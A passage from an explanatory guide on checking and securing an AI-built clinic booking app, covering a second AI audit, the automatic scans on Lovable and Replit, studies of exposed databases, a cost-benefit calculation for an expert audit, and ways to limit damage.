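For every flaw it reports, the second agent should give steps that the owner can follow on a test copy. If the steps are "log in as Ben, open this address, read Anna's phone number", the owner can confirm the flaw without understanding its cause. If the steps don't work, the flaw may not exist, or the agent may have described it badly.

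Researchers have measured this check better than the others, but only in an elaborate form. In the study of 200 applications, each application went through four AI audits that together used about 14 million tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge). The clinic's single audit would probably find fewer flaws. The advantage of hiding the first report is inferred from other experiments. The second agent may still miss faults that depend on how this clinic works.

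### What the building platforms check

If the owner uses a platform that builds and hosts the application, some checks run without the owner asking for them. In June 2026, Lovable began scanning applications automatically before they are published, as Fla reports in *Lovable adds automatic security scanning before publishing*. The scan takes about 10 to 15 seconds, according to Lovable's announcement. The table compares it with the checks on Replit, a similar platform, using Lovable's documentation and Replit's pages *Project Security Center*, *Black box pen tests* and *Agent security scans*.

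| | Lovable | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that run automatically | Database access rules and settings, tools open to AI assistants without a login, outside packages with known flaws | Outside packages with known flaws, a light check of files the agent changes, a scan before publishing |
| Checks the user normally has to start | A review of all the application's code | A review of all the code (for paying users) and a test of the running application |
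| Publishing with a critical finding | Possible unless the workspace blocks it | Possible only if the blocking setting is off |

On Lovable, the automatic scan should flag a table of appointments that has no access rules. It doesn't cover faults in the application's own code, such as a function that lets any logged-in patient cancel any appointment. A clinic's owner could easily take a clean result to mean that the whole application is secure. The announcement lists "authorization gaps" among the things the quick scan looks for, but the current documentation assigns weak access checks in the code to the advanced review. That review is free, so the owner has little reason to skip it.

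Replit's test of the running application includes a version of the Anna and Ben test. For applications that use the login service Clerk, it creates an artificial user, and adds a second when checking whether one account can reach another's data. Replit warns that a scan is not a complete security review, and Lovable advises people whose applications handle sensitive data to consider a professional review.

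Independent evidence on these checks is thin and dated. In November 2025, OX Security, which sells protection for AI-generated code, asked Lovable and two similar platforms, Base44 and Bolt, to each build a simple application (*Are AI App Builders Secure?*, 2025). All three failed a basic security test for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets text entered by one visitor run as a program in another visitor's browser. At the clinic, a stranger could put such text in the comment field of a booking, and it would run when the receptionist opened the appointment. OX Security concluded that the platforms' own scans did not reliably detect such flaws. The test came before Lovable introduced its automatic scan, so it doesn't show how well the current checks work.

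### When an expert audit is worth its price

An expert can look for flaws in the code, the database and the running application together, and can ask how the clinic works. Whether this is worth paying for depends on four quantities:

expected benefit = chance of a serious flaw × chance that the audit finds it × loss avoided

The audit is worth buying if this benefit exceeds its price. A flaw should count as found only if someone also fixes it, because reporting a flaw does not remove it.

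The first quantity is very uncertain. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the applications they audited. About a fifth of those flaws were below high severity, so the share of applications with a serious one is probably somewhat lower. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a study by the security company Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt. The study examined 34,545 Lovable projects that store their data with the database service Supabase, and 24,664 of them sent database records to a visitor who opened the page without logging in. Many of these records could be meant for the public, like a list of treatments, but 7,403 projects (21% of those examined) sent records with email addresses.

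Some of those addresses were public contacts or test data, and the sample does not represent all Lovable applications. Crissy Field also sells security audits. The projects date from December 2025 to September 2026, both before and after Lovable introduced its automatic scan, so the total doesn't show whether the scan helped.

A third study gives a much lower figure. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without credentials. Abbi Labs puts the number of websites checked at about 300,000, which makes the share roughly 5%. But UpGuard checked each site only for a table called "users", so it would have missed an open table of appointments. AI also may not have built all of the sites.

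The other figures here are invented. Suppose the audit costs €3,000 and has an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw, which the clinic then repairs. If the flaw is left unrepaired, there is a 20% chance that someone exploits it and the clinic loses €60,000, so the average loss is €12,000.

| Situation | Chance of a serious flaw | Chance the audit finds it | Average loss from the flaw | Expected benefit of the audit |
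|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the 200 audited applications | 64% | 80% | €12,000 | €6,144 |
| Break-even point | 31.25% | 80% | €12,000 | €3,000 |
| Based on exposed email addresses | 21% | 80% | €12,000 | €2,016 |
| Based on open "users" tables | 5% | 80% | €12,000 | €480 |
| First case, after cheaper checks | 32% | 60% | €12,000 | €2,304 |
| First case, without health data | 64% | 80% | €3,000 | €1,536 |

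The audit is worth €3,000 only if the chance of a serious flaw is above 31.25% (3,000 / (0.8 × 12,000)), and the figures from the three studies fall on both sides of that threshold. In the fifth row, the cheaper checks have already removed half of the risk. They have also removed the flaws that are easiest to find, so the auditor's chance of success falls to 60% and the audit is no longer worth its price.

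These figures count only the clinic's loss, but a patient whose diagnosis becomes public suffers a loss too. If including patients' losses raises the average to €30,000, the break-even point drops to 12.5%, and the audit is worthwhile even at a 21% chance of a flaw. A clinic that handles health data should include patients' losses, and it may also have legal duties that apply regardless of this calculation.

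An audit covers one version of the application. Crissy Field recommends a review before the application holds real customer data and another after any major change, so a clinic that keeps adding features should expect to pay more than once. If the audits cost more than a subscription to an established booking service, the subscription may be the better choice.

### Limiting the harm from flaws that remain

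If the application stores no health data, the average loss in the example falls to €3,000 (last row of the table). The audit would then not be worth its price even if the application were certain to have a flaw (0.8 × €3,000 = €2,400). The clinic can keep diagnoses and reasons for visits in its existing records system and store only each patient's name, contact detail and appointment time in the booking application. Even these can be sensitive if the clinic treats only one kind of illness.

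The application can also delete old bookings. With 30 appointments a day over 250 working days, it would hold 7,500 past appointments after a year. If it deleted each one a month after the visit, it would hold about 625.

Keeping data out of the application also protects against flaws that its owner could not have fixed. CERT/CC's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (July 2026) described a flaw in Adalo, a no-code application platform. Anyone with a login could retrieve the full user records of any application on the platform, however its builder had configured it. The flaw affected more than a million applications. The clinic could not have prevented such a leak by setting acceptance conditions or auditing its own application.

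Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) mentions medical records among the data that security researchers had found in exposed applications. One company, Red Access, found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with tools such as Lovable and Replit. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data.

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker or a mistaken agent can reach. The booking application may need to see which hours are free, but it doesn't need to open the clinic's patient files or email. The agent can build and test everything with invented patients, so it never needs a password to the real data. These limits protect the records system even if the booking application is badly flawed, but they don't protect the names and appointments stored in the application.

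Backups protect against lost or damaged bookings but not against leaks, and a careless backup can cause a leak. In one case that Deng and colleagues describe, an application exported its database to backup files that the user was expected to keep out of the published code. The user published them on GitHub, exposing names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The clinic should store its backups privately, where the agent can't delete them, and restore one on a test copy to check that it works.

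A gradual release limits how many people a fault can affect. The clinic could invite 20 patients for the first two weeks and keep taking everyone else's bookings by telephone. Staff would compare the application's calendar with the payments each evening. Complaints and mismatches would reveal slow pages, lost bookings and confusing screens. They would probably not reveal a data leak, so two weeks without reported problems would not justify storing diagnoses.

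Before the first patient books, the owner should also know how to take the application offline and whom to call. European data protection law may require a clinic to report a leak of personal data within 72 hours of learning about it.
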